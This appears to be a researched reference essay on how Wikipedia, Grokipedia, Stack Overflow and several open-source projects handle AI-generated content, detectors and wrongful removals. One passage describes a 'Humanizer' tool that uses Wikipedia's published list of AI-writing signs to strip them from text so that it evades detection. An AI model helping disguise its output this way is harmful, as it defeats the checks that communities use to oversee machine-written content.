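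G15 and the November guideline may have caused the fall from 20% to 15 or 16%, since both were in force by then, but the March ban came too late to account for much of it. Lebleu offers another explanation, that newer models write in ways Pangram can't yet detect. In that case the true share could have stayed level or even risen. Even a real fall would not show that the encyclopedia had improved, because some of the missing text might have been sound.

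### Other language editions

Each language edition makes its own rules, and English Wikipedia's go further than some. The editor of 16 years who complained about a false accusation describes both the English and the German rules as extreme. The Chinese edition is at a much earlier stage, where 林 found a placeholder page for an AI clean-up project, dating only from 29 September 2026, and a proposal for a second project to maintain machine-generated content. Paste Check, however, has been on by default in all the other editions since 8 October 2026.

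The differences matter to English Wikipedia because of its translation exception. Editors may not ask an LLM to write an article on a Chinese bridge, but they may use one to translate the Chinese edition's article on it. If a machine wrote the Chinese article and nobody checked it, its claims can enter English Wikipedia through a permitted translation. The editor who adds them still has to show that the sources support them.

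## Encyclopedias that publish machine-written articles by default

English Wikipedia now bans most machine-generated text, but programs have written articles for Wikipedia almost since it began. According to *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, the site's first bot turned United States census results into articles. Programs have since generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. One user generated over a million articles of disputed quality for the Egyptian Arabic edition.

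At that volume, nobody can read each article before it goes live, so these editions in effect accept machine-written articles by default. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, does the same with articles from a large language model.

### Lsjbot: approving a program instead of an article

Sverker Johansson had edited Wikipedia by hand for four years when he turned to bots in 2011. His program, Lsjbot, writes short articles about living things and about places such as rivers, dams and mountains. It uses templates rather than a language model, inserting values from a database, such as the Catalogue of Life for species or GeoNames for places, into sentences that Johansson wrote in advance. A beetle's scientific name, its family and the year someone first described it are enough for a two-sentence article.

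By June 2013 Lsjbot had written 454,000 of the Swedish edition's first million articles, including the millionth. In 2014 it wrote up to 10,000 a day, and by January 2019 its total had reached 9.5 million. About two-thirds were in Cebuano, a Philippine language that Johansson's wife speaks natively, and most of the rest were in Swedish.

One reason to allow machine-written articles was that small editions have few volunteers, and Reeves and Simperl describe article-writing bots as a way to fill the gap. Johansson also argued that without bots, articles are "mainly written by young, white, male nerds" and reflect their interests. A bot that works through a database gives obscure beetles the same treatment as well-known ones.

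Checking also took little time, because editors could judge the program instead of each article. If they spent 100 hours examining a sample and then let the bot write a million articles, that would be about a third of a second per article. A template can't add a claim that the database lacks, so a good sample reveals a lot about the rest. But the template copies any errors in the database. If the database lists one lake twice under different spellings, the bot writes two articles about the same lake.

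The larger problem was that, although anyone may correct these articles after publication, there are far too few people to do it. By February 2020, Lsjbot had made more than 24 million of the Cebuano edition's 29.5 million edits. Bots were 30 of its 35 most active editors, and no human was in the top ten. Spending one minute on each of the bot's roughly six million Cebuano articles would take volunteers about 100,000 hours, or fifty years of full-time work for one person.

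Lsjbot no longer creates articles in Swedish or in Waray, another Philippine language. Johansson said that opinions had shifted among Swedish editors and that Waray editors couldn't reach a consensus on automatic creation. By 2020 the bot was only doing maintenance in Cebuano. Critics had complained that its short articles lacked meaningful content, an objection more to their value than to their accuracy.

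Editors of Swedish Wikipedia also seem to have removed many of Lsjbot's articles. The bot had created roughly 3.2 million there by 2019, and the edition had about 546,000 articles by other authors in 2013, but it now has only 2.63 million in total. Unless articles by other authors have disappeared too, about a million of the bot's have been deleted or merged. Their uniformity probably made this easier, since editors can decide on a whole class of near-identical articles at once.

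### How a reader corrects Grokipedia

Grokipedia started with about 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by August 2026. Grok, xAI's language model, writes and revises them. Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete." Some articles are still close copies of Wikipedia's, which Wikipedia's license permits.

Readers can't edit Grokipedia articles directly. Someone who finds a mistake must log in, highlight the passage and suggest a change through a form. The suggestion then appears in a public log as "in review", Grok approves or rejects it, and an approved change becomes "implemented" when it reaches the article (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*).

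On Grokipedia, the burden of proof is on the reader who disputes a sentence. Grok can publish a sentence without first showing anyone that it is right, and the sentence stays if nobody rules on a reader's suggested correction. In practice, the standard of proof is whatever Grok accepts, though Grok also wrote the sentence. Wikipedia's verifiability policy instead places the burden on the editor who adds or restores the material.

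This can still work well if decisions are quick and sound. They were quick at first. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research center at Columbia University, collected edits from the site's public feed between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that the median suggestion received a decision in about three minutes, according to DiResta and Robertson. The Tow Center also found spam, vandalism and attempts at political slanting among the genuine corrections, so approving every suggestion would have done harm.

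DiResta and Robertson later examined 225,496 suggestions across 34,519 pages. Before late April 2026, Grokipedia had approved or implemented 76.5% of the suggestions that concerned facts. But Grok's own accounts had submitted 57.8% of all suggestions, so if Grok approved every one of its own, the approval rate for people could have been as low as about 44%. Nobody checked a sample of the decisions against sources, so the approval rate doesn't show whether they were right.

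The log is unreliable. After Grok apparently rewrote much of the encyclopedia on 14 March, many suggestions it had accepted appeared as rejected, because the passages readers had highlighted no longer existed. The entry on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from launch week. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include their content. The true approval rate may therefore have been higher than the logged rate.

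### The queue stops, and starts again

Grok stopped deciding on suggestions around 24 April. On the ChatGPT page, it approved twelve suggestions submitted that day and none submitted afterward. DiResta and Robertson suspected at first that it was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested adding the undisputed fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Their suggestion remained in review, along with earlier ones making the same point. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no change to the text of any article.

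By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People were still submitting about 216 a week on the pages examined, which would account for only some 3,000 since the stoppage. If both figures cover the same pages, most of the backlog predated the stoppage, so reviews were already falling behind. DiResta and Robertson rule out a flood of junk as the cause, because 97% of submissions were labeled as factual updates. The label doesn't guarantee accuracy, but Grok had been accepting most of these updates until the stoppage.

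The stoppage affected a few people most. Thirteen contributors had made 42.6% of all human suggestions, and the busiest had submitted more than 8,000 corrections across 4,000 pages. More than half of contributors had made only one suggestion. Grokipedia therefore relied on a small group of unpaid contributors to correct six million articles, and xAI gave them no public explanation when their work stopped having any effect.

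Silverman (2026) reported in *Briefing* that Grokipedia was accepting changes again by the end of September, after a pause of more than five months. Silverman's co-author, Alexios Mantzarlis, then checked its pages for ten countries that had changed leaders since April and found the wrong head of government on eight of them. The United Kingdom's page still listed Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Wikipedia's editors had updated their page the day Burnham took over.

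Mantzarlis chose pages that were likely to be out of date and checked them only days after the restart, so eight in ten is not an error rate for the whole site. It does indicate that restarting the queue did not immediately bring even prominent pages up to date. Some pages contradicted themselves. The SpaceX page mentioned the share sale near the top but treated it as a future event further down. Silverman does not report what happened to the 13,002 waiting suggestions.

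### Errors, sources and added coverage

The most detailed count of errors covers a single article. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), the journalist Bill Adair describes reading two entries about himself. One gave him the 19-year minor league baseball career of another Bill Adair, who died in 2002. The other was about the right person, but he found 32 errors in its 5,600 words. Both entries were labeled as fact-checked by Grok.

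Adair classed only seven of the 32 as details Grok had apparently made up, such as an award from Manhattan College. He could spot all seven without checking a source because the article was about his own life. Hardly any other reader could, so a rule that leaves errors in place until a reader objects would catch few of them. But one article can't show how accurate the site is, and the subject of a biography is an unusually strict judge.

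Even so, Adair thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia. Wikipedia's article about him is 700 words long and contains no errors, but he says it dwells on trivial events, neglects larger ones and has no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's article has a section of criticism and includes details from scattered websites. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and now criticizes it, likewise found correct additions and invented facts in Grokipedia's entry on him.

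Studies of larger samples have mostly measured what Grokipedia cites. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts in September 2026, using nearly 600,000 citations. A language model sorted the citations by type of source, and two people checked a sample of the results.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
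| Average length in words | 10,201 | 11,785 |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| Share of citations to news reporting | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic share, history and society articles | 36% | 14% |
| Academic share, science and technology articles | 35% | 25% |

*Sourcing of 1,000 matched articles, from Mehdizadeh and colleagues.*

Grokipedia's share of citations to user-generated content, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's. Its share of citations to advocacy groups and think tanks was 2.7 times Wikipedia's. Lower citation density matters for the burden of proof because a reader who doubts a sentence has fewer sources to check and must do more research before suggesting a correction.

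These figures describe types of sources, and a blog post can be right where a newspaper is wrong. Mehdizadeh and colleagues didn't test whether the citations supported the claims. They also drew their sample from Wikipedia's most-edited articles, where volunteers have done the most work. On obscure subjects, where machine-written coverage would be most useful, the gap could be smaller, or Grokipedia could even be better.

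Mehdizadeh and colleagues review earlier research that points in a similar direction. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cited more sources that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally unreliable". Mohammadi and Yasseri found that about a third of its entries closely resembled Wikipedia's, while the rewritten ones were longer and had fewer references per word. These findings don't give an error rate. In November 2025, PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that Adair founded, found a clear example of a failed citation. Grokipedia had copied Wikipedia's article on the singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021, citing an article from 2017.

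Grokipedia may also have improved Wikipedia. Leung and Strumpf, also in that review, studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that those with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more views and more human editing. Editing increased more where the two versions differed more. Editors may have used Grokipedia to find gaps in Wikipedia, or gone to Wikipedia to defend its version. Either would be a benefit of machine-written coverage that is separate from the quality of Grokipedia's own articles.

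### Which problems come from the default

The example at the start of this reference shows how the case for publishing by default depends on how quickly bad articles are corrected. In that example, publishing an article unread made sense only if it had at least a 75% chance of being good. If a fast correction queue cut the harm done by a bad article from twelve hours to one, the cutoff would fall to 20%, and an encyclopedia could reasonably publish articles with a 50% chance of being good. If the queue later stopped and the harm returned to twelve hours, those articles would no longer be worth having, but they would already be online.

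xAI was responsible for the stoppage and for saying nothing about it. A default-accept rule requires neither, and Wikipedia also lets most edits go live before anyone reviews them. Any Wikipedia volunteer can correct an error, though none has to, so corrections don't depend on one person. On Grokipedia, only Grok can change an article, so readers can't fix errors themselves if xAI stops running the review. The page with the outdated prime minister is an example. It was presumably correct when Grok wrote it, so checking it before publication wouldn't have helped.

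Adair's 32 errors differ because they were in an article that Grok had published without a person checking it, and even a queue that worked perfectly would have left them there until someone noticed. The Cebuano edition has a related problem, even though it has no neglectful owner. Anyone can edit its articles, but the program created them much faster than its few human editors could look after them. Opening Grokipedia to direct editing would therefore end its dependence on xAI but might not supply enough people to check six million articles.

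DiResta and Robertson found that millions of Grokipedia's minor pages have no recorded visits, but errors on such pages can still reach people through chatbots. An analysis by Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, counted roughly 356,000 citations to Grokipedia across AI systems by March 2026, compared with about 25 million to Wikipedia. Chatbots have used Grokipedia for obscure questions in particular. Someone who gets a wrong answer this way may never open the Grokipedia page, which has the form for reporting the error.

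## Stack Overflow's AI ban and the risk of removing the wrong work

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, accepts answers by default, publishing them immediately and letting other users vote them up or down. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, the site's volunteer moderators made an exception and banned answers generated with it. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes their reason: "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". Many of the answers were wrong but convincing, so voters could easily miss the errors.

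To enforce the ban, moderators had to decide whether a person or an AI had written an answer. They could suspend a user for 30 days on a first offense. By the following spring, the company that owns the site had concluded that moderators were often punishing the wrong people.

### The company raises the standard of proof

On 29 May 2023 the company told moderators across Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow, to stop using AI detectors as evidence and to stop suspending people for AI use in general. Under the full instructions, which Stack Exchange (2023) published about two months later, the only acceptable evidence was the author's own admission, "freely given". Obvious chatbot leftovers, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission, much as they later did under Wikipedia's rule G15. Unusually fast answering was a reason to check the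 quality of a user's answers but not to suspend anyone. Moderators could still act against people who kept posting poor answers, provided they based the case on quality.

The ban remained, but moderators could now enforce it only against people who confessed or forgot to delete the chatbot's own remarks.

The company gave two reasons. It had run detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and they labeled 32% of these as AI-generated. Even when it counted only posts that more than one detector flagged, the error rate was about 12%. It had also found that users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their participation would predict, users in India 1.75 times as many, and users in the United States 0.6 times as many. The company suspected that detectors were flagging writing habits common among people who write English as a second language. A commenter objected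 that people in some countries may have used ChatGPT more. Only the company could link users to countries in bulk, so nobody else could test either explanation.

### What the suspension figures could show

The company released more data in June. In *GPT on the platform*, Philippe Beaudette, then the company's vice president of community, looked at users who posted at least three answers in a week. Before moderators could suspend people for AI use, they suspended about 0.4% of these users within three weeks, compared with 6.6% afterward.

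The company also estimated how many AI answers the site was receiving. Stack Overflow saves a draft whenever a writer pauses, so an answer pasted in from elsewhere usually leaves few drafts. By this measure, the site received around 700 AI answers a week in early 2023, or 2.5% of the total, and 70 to 100 a week by June. If every suspended user had posted three AI answers, there should have been at least 330. Philippe concluded that many suspensions were probably mistakes.

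This inference is weaker than it looks. A total of 330 implies about 110 such users a week, each posting only AI answers. If only one in three of their answers came from a chatbot, the total would be 110, barely above the company's estimate. The draft count also misses people who paste text and then edit it at length. Philippe conceded that measurement error or a change in behavior could explain the gap but thought the evidence was against either explanation.

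Philippe also reported that when users appealed, staff often couldn't substantiate suspensions for AI use, although they could almost always verify other kinds. But under the company's internal guidance at the time, staff were almost never supposed to ask moderators why they had acted, so they may have missed evidence that the moderators had.

Neither side could measure how often moderators were wrong. Philippe acknowledged that the company couldn't list cases in which it knew a moderator had made a mistake, because that would require a reliable way to tell human text from AI text. Critics replied that the company had tested software, whereas moderators combined several kinds of evidence. With so little proof, the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof. It had effectively fallen on suspended users, who had no good way to prove they had written their own answers. The company shifted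 it to moderators, who could then remove very little.

### The strike and the rule since then

On 5 June 2023, moderators and other users went on strike. They argued that the instruction let people post nearly any AI answer, including false and plagiarized ones, and that it overrode rules the communities had chosen. The company said 22% of moderators were taking part, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). A representative of the strikers said the 22% included most of the most active moderators.

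The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August. Moderators could again remove a post based on one strong sign of AI use (one that almost never occurs in human writing) or several weaker signs. They would warn users before suspending them. In the interim policy that followed, Stack Exchange kept the list of signs secret at the moderators' request, because publishing it would help people evade detection. Moderators don't have to explain each removal, but they must be able to give reasons if staff ask.

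The ban apparently still stands. Stack Overflow's help pages prohibit AI-generated content and warn that moderators will probably delete it. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reported that the ban was still in force when the company began testing Answer Assistant on other sites in the network. The tool writes answers but hides them until people have verified and edited them. This rule rejects machine-generated answers by default but still allows good ones to be published.

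Moderators now have far less to check. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, counted 969 new questions in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022.

### Two kinds of false deletion

The company and the strikers argued about human work that moderators mistake for machine work. A ban on AI text also removes sound machine work, such as a correct and useful chatbot answer. Moderators who delete a person's answer by mistake have misapplied the rule, but deleting a correct chatbot answer follows the rule, so any fault is in the rule itself.

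Better detectors help only by reducing the number of human answers mistaken for machine-generated ones. A site that relied on a perfect detector would still delete every correct machine-generated answer.

How much it matters that the ban removes correct answers depends on the reason for the ban. Stack Overflow notes in its help pages that AI tools fabricate information, which is no reason to delete a correct answer. It also argues that people who wanted a chatbot's answer could have asked a chatbot themselves. If so, even a correct chatbot answer adds little to the site, and little is lost by removing it. But an answer that programmers have tested and voted up is more useful to later readers than a fresh one from a chatbot.

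Some evidence suggests that communities lose useful answers when they ban AI. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compares Stack Exchange sites that adopted official bans with sites that did not. On sites with a ban, people asked more questions, but a smaller share of questions received a satisfactory answer within the expected time. That share fell where LLMs answer reliably and users have little need for social exchange, as expected if bans remove good AI-generated answers. Part of the fall may be due to the extra questions. The effects appeared only on sites outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so the study is not evidence that Stack Overflow lost good answers this way.

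### How many flags are wrong

Even if a detector wrongly flags only 1% of human text, a much larger share of its flags can be wrong, depending on how much of the incoming text is AI-written. If the detector catches 90% of AI text and 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-written, it flags 180 of them and 8 of the 800 human posts, so about 4% of its flags are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 posts are AI-written, it flags 18 of them and about 10 of the 980 human posts, so about 35% of its flags are wrong.

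Let *a* be the share of posts that AI wrote, *h* the share of AI posts that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human posts that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *a*) / [*f*(1 − *a*) + *ha*].

| AI-written posts per 1,000 | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Sound AI posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 5 | 1% | 180 |
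| 200 | 180 | 8 | 4% | 72 |
| 50 | 45 | 9.5 | 17% | 18 |
| 20 | 18 | 9.8 | 35% | 7.2 |

*Expected results for a detector with h = 90% and f = 1%. The last column assumes, for illustration, that 40% of AI posts are sound.*

The last column has the opposite trend. When AI text is rare, a site that deletes every flagged post loses slightly more human posts than sound AI posts. When half the posts are AI-written, it loses 36 times as many sound AI posts as human ones. As the share of AI posts grows, a flag is more likely to be correct, but the ban also removes more sound posts.

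The same arithmetic gives even worse results for the company's 2023 figures. Philippe said that the company could start discussing the use of detectors once they wrongly flagged fewer than one human post in 50. If 2.5% of answers were AI-generated and a detector caught 90% of them, a false-flag rate of one in 50 would make 46% of its flags wrong. The Hugging Face detector, which the company tested most closely, wrongly flagged 18% of 500 older answers at its middle setting. On the same assumptions, about 89% of its flags would be wrong.

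Moderators, however, mostly ran detectors on posts that somebody already found suspicious, not on random ones. If half of the suspicious posts were AI-written, about 17% of the Hugging Face detector's flags would have been wrong. That figure is probably too low, because detectors may well be more likely to flag human-written posts that people find suspicious.

Checking several posts by the same person helps less than it might seem. Stack Exchange warned that a detector that misjudges one of a person's answers may be more likely to misjudge the others, because they share a writing style. Wikipedia's presumptive removal carries a similar risk if editors match a contributor's edits mainly by style.

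### How accurate detectors are now

The most encouraging result for a current detector comes from Pangram, which Wiki Education uses. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram, given no date information, classified as human all the student edits it was tested on from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release. This is strong evidence that it rarely flags human encyclopedia prose, but it doesn't prove that the false-positive rate is zero. If a detector made no errors in 1,000 texts, for example, its true rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, if 2% of posts were AI-written, one flag in seven would be wrong. A test on old text also can't measure how much AI writing the detector misses.

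In everyday use, Pangram wrongly flagged some students' bibliographies and outlines, which contain lists and fragments instead of ordinary sentences. Wiki Education turned off the alerts for those exercises and began sending Pangram only the extracted prose. Pangram also flagged students who had copied an AI-written passage from an existing Wikipedia article in order to improve it. These flags were accurate about the text, but treating them as evidence against the students would have been a mistake.

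Detectors make more errors on human writing that has been machine-translated. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test of 14 detectors by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which the detectors misclassified 4% of human-written texts but 24% of those that software had translated into English. If the human posts in the example were all translations of this kind and 20% of posts were AI-written, slightly more than half of the flags would be wrong. A person who writes in Portuguese and uses translation software is an author in the ordinary sense, but a detector may still flag the translation as AI-written.

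Stack Exchange cited research in which detectors labeled as AI-generated roughly 45% to 80% of text that people had written directly in English as a second language. The research tested detectors from early 2023, and newer ones may do much better. Pangram's clean record on American-style coursework doesn't show that it would do as well on a global programming site, where people write quite differently.

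Light AI editing is a harder case because the right answer isn't always clear. Pangram, for example, flags text from Grammarly's more advanced features, though that text may still express the writer's own ideas. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 other detectors on tasks that Wikipedia editors give to LLMs, such as continuing a paragraph, summarizing an article or making a biased sentence neutral. Average accuracy was 10% to 40% lower than on earlier tests, which mostly used whole texts that models had written from a short prompt. The new text was closer to human writing because the models had human material to work from. Accuracy combines missed AI text with false accusations, so we can't tell from the drop how many more people a detector would wrongly flag. The test also used older models, such as GPT-4o.

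### Who flags AI text on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors often rely on their own judgment. In a November 2026 study, Morgenstern and colleagues collected all 11,882 tags that editors had placed on English Wikipedia pages to mark suspected AI text between October 2024 and September 2026. A tag adds a banner warning other editors to treat the text as suspect, but it doesn't delete anything.

Three of the 797 editors placed about 70% of the tags, very roughly 2,500 each, while the rest averaged around four. Those three may be the best judges on the site, but if one of them has a mistaken rule of thumb, it can affect thousands of pages. The large number of tags also doesn't mean that many people reached the same conclusion independently.

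Only about half the tags came with a reason, and the reasons became less informative. In December 2025, roughly 80% of the reasons cited a feature of the text. By September 2026, fewer than 20% did, and most cited an outside authority instead. From July onward, more than half cited the AI noticeboard, where volunteers coordinate the clean-up. Over the whole period, 1,475 of the 1,801 reasons that linked to the noticeboard contained only that link. The trend remained when Morgenstern and colleagues excluded the three busiest editors, although it started later.

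A link may lead to a careful discussion with better evidence than any remark about vocabulary. Editors who work through a hundred articles by one contributor also have little reason to repeat the same explanation each time. But an author who wants to contest the tag has no specific claim to answer. The study didn't check whether the tags were right, so a short reason isn't evidence that a tag was wrong.

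People's judgments about whether text is AI-generated also depend on the setting. Students surveyed in Vermont thought that neutral, unemotional writing was a sign of AI, while Wikipedia's editors were suspicious of enthusiasm and promotional language. Each group noticed text that broke its own conventions. New Wikipedia editors are presumably the most likely to break Wikipedia's conventions without using a chatbot.

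Explaining the signs of AI writing, however, can help people hide them. Wikipedia's volunteers publish a list of signs, and Morgenstern and colleagues describe a popular tool called Humanizer that uses the list to remove them from text. Stack Exchange avoids this by keeping its signs secret, but then accused users can't see the evidence they need to rebut.

### What wrongful removal does to contributors

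Stack Overflow's evidence about newcomers is suggestive at best. The company told IT Brew that detector use had coincided with a sharp rise in suspensions of people with "little or no prior content contributions", including people whose work was original. It couldn't identify which suspensions were wrong, so it couldn't compare wrongful suspensions of newcomers with those of other users.

Philippe's figures show why newcomers might be at particular risk. Only 32% of the users who posted three or more answers in a given week had also done so in any of the previous eight weeks. Most were new, returning or suddenly more active. This description fits both enthusiastic beginners and people who have just discovered ChatGPT.

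Philippe also wrote that deleting people's work for reasons they consider unjust often has nearly the same long-term effects as suspending them, including that they leave and may take others with them. This is a community manager's professional judgment, not backed by published data. Many newcomers to Wikipedia's draft queue also never returned after a review, but those reviews weren't accusations, and the newcomers might have left anyway.

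The company also claimed more broadly that false suspensions had helped drive away established contributors. The number of people posting three or more answers a week fell by 42% in about six months. Philippe calculated that suspensions could account for a weekly fall of about 2.2%, close to the actual 2.4%. The calculation assumes that moderators suspended regular contributors as often as everyone else, which is much of what the company needed to show. It also compares suspensions with the entire decline, although the number of regular contributors had been falling slowly for years.

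AI itself is a strong rival explanation for Stack Overflow's decline. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. The study found that the most reputable contributors were leaving disproportionately and that generative AI appeared to be speeding this up. The number of questions also kept falling for three years after the company ended the first-offense suspensions. Wrongful suspensions may have worsened the decline in early 2023, but the site would probably have shrunk dramatically without them.

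### Which safeguards help

The least burdensome safeguard is to warn people before they post. Moderators had found that many of the users they warned or suspended didn't know about the ban. Stack Overflow tested a banner reminding people of the ban, and Stack Exchange (2024) reported fewer AI flags and no significant change in how many people answered. The banner therefore did not visibly deter honest users, though some users may have started disguising their AI text better.

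Requiring evidence beyond style reduces the number of human posts mistaken for AI, but it also misses more AI text. In the earlier example, with 20 AI posts in 1,000, 18 flags were right and about 10 were wrong. A moderator might also require a second sign, such as an invented function name or several long answers within a minute. If 80% of the flagged AI posts and only 10% of the flagged human posts have one, about 14 correct flags and one wrong one remain, so the share of wrong flags falls from 35% to about 6%. This works only if the second sign is largely independent of the first. Another detector often isn't, because it may react to the same style.

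A stricter standard of proof makes the most sense for suspensions, which affect everything a person might contribute. The preprint server arXiv likewise has separate standards for papers and penalties.

Appeals work only if the person hearing them has evidence to examine. Before the strike, Stack Exchange's staff generally upheld moderators' decisions without asking for their reasons, so an innocent user had little chance of winning an appeal. Since the settlement, staff can ask which signs a moderator relied on. A forum operator quoted in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?* instead has an AI agent flag suspicious topics by new members and politely explain why. Moderators then release any topics flagged by mistake. The operator calls the agent very accurate but gives no error rate.

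All these measures protect people whose work a moderator mistakes for AI output. To protect sound AI output as well, the site must be willing to restore text on its merits. Wiki Education does this for flagged text that passes verification, so nobody had to decide whether to believe the many students who swore they had written the text themselves. On Stack Overflow, the equivalent would be to restore an answer once someone has run its code and confirmed that it solves the problem. Testing takes a few minutes for a short script but can take hours for advice about a large system, and the author may have left by the time anyone tests the answer.

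## Gentoo, NetBSD, QEMU and Zig: software projects that refuse AI-generated code

Stack Overflow's moderators had to work out whether a chatbot had written an answer. Software projects have long put part of that work on contributors, who must vouch for where their code came from. Four projects went further and banned AI-generated code: Gentoo, a version of Linux; NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system; QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another; and Zig, a programming language. QEMU replaced its ban with a set of conditions in December 2026, but the other three bans apparently still stand.

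### What each project refuses

Gentoo's council unanimously approved its ban on 14 April 2024. According to *AI policy approved* (Górny, 2024), the ban forbids any content created "with the assistance of" AI language tools, so it covers documentation as well as code, and AI-assisted as well as machine-generated work. The council may revisit the ban if someone makes the case for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. Any exception would therefore cover a tool, so contributors cannot get one by showing that a particular fix works. The resolution specifies no penalty. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026) still included Gentoo's among the 70 policies it surveyed early that year.

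NetBSD already barred developers from adding "tainted" code, and in May 2024 it added a sentence about LLMs to its guidelines. Under NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), LLM output "is presumed to be tainted code", and nobody may add it without prior written approval from core, the group that runs the project. The rule doesn't specify a penalty or what would persuade core, though the surrounding text gives some indication of the latter. A developer who brings in someone else's code must ask whoever wrote it whether they wrote all of it and copied nothing, and a model can't answer that reliably. A poster in *Will FreeBSD adopt a No-AI policy or such?* quoted the same wording as current in 2026, which is weak evidence that the rule still applies.

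QEMU adopted its ban in 2025. Its *Code provenance* policy committed the project to declining any contribution if AI use was "either known or suspected". This standard of proof was much lower than Stack Overflow's, and the policy gave contributors no procedure for rebutting a suspicion. But QEMU would only reject the patch (the proposed change), without suspending the contributor. Contributors could still use AI for research or debugging if none of its output ended up in the patch. Anyone who wanted an exception had to describe the tool, the model and the intended use on the developers' mailing list, and explain how that use would satisfy QEMU's rules on the origin of code.

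Zig has the broadest ban. Its *Code of Conduct* prohibits, without exception, LLM-generated code and prose and the use of an LLM to correct spelling, translate, brainstorm or find bugs. Andrew Kelley and Loris Cro, who are paid by the Zig Software Foundation, handle complaints and can remove people from the project's forums. Participants may not publicly accuse anyone of a breach. This protects innocent contributors from public suspicion, but it keeps outsiders from seeing how often Kelley and Cro enforce the rule.

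### Signing for code that a model wrote

QEMU based its ban on the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that many open-source projects use. Contributors accept it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change. They thereby certify that at least one of these is true:

- They created the code, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's license.
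- The code is based on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source license.
- Someone who certified one of these statements gave them the code, and they haven't modified it.

The signature places a light burden of production on the contributor. A QEMU maintainer must check that the signature line is there, but normally takes the contributor's word that it is true.

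QEMU argued that nobody could give that assurance for a model's output. Models learn from large amounts of code, some of it under restrictive licenses. Even if all of it were open source, some of the licenses would be incompatible with QEMU's own. If the model reproduces some of that code, the contributor usually can't tell, and so doesn't know what the output is based on or which license applies. That undermines the second statement. The third doesn't help, because a model can't certify anything. QEMU's *docs*, the 2025 proposal for the ban, concluded that it wasn't credible "(today)" for a contributor to claim compliance, and suggested revisiting the ban once the law was clearer.

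This argument is disputable. The first statement covers code that a contributor created only "in part", which might describe someone who directs a model and edits the result. The second need only be true to the best of the contributor's knowledge, and human programmers can also reproduce code they have read without realizing it. OpenInfra's *AI policy* uses the same certificate but welcomes AI-assisted work if an accountable person signs for it and fully understands it. But someone can understand every line of a function without knowing where it came from, so OpenInfra's condition helps more with code quality than with copyright compliance.

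AI-generated code also raises the copyright questions of whether anybody owns what a model writes and whether the model has copied something that somebody already owns. Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, a May 2026 proposal to relax QEMU's ban, notes that the answer to the first seems to be converging on "nobody" while the second remains open. GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI have since won the first major appellate ruling on how AI coding tools can use open-source code, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*. The ruling probably reassures companies that make such tools more than it helps a volunteer who has to sign for one particular piece of output.

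### Other reasons would justify other rules

The replies to Bonzini's proposal show why a project's reason for refusing AI-generated code matters. The draft allowed small AI-generated changes and let individual maintainers agree to larger ones. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, thought this discretion made sense if the problem was workload, since maintainers can decide how much reviewing they are willing to do. But Maydell argued that the limit should apply to the whole project if the concern was that QEMU might have to remove copied code later. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer could judge when code was so specific to QEMU that it was unlikely to have been copied.

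In heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, Michał Górny, who announced Gentoo's policy, accepts that LLMs can help people who know what they are doing, but doesn't trust every contributor to be one of them. A project worried only about quality could adopt a weaker rule than a ban, such as requiring tests or accepting AI-assisted code only from people with a good record.

In *Zig President Says AI Coding Contributions Are ‘Invariably Garbage’* (2026), Kelley says AI-assisted contributions have "negative value" because they take up the time of the handful of core team members who must review them. Limiting how many patches a newcomer can submit would also address this, and the limit would apply to bad patches that people wrote themselves.

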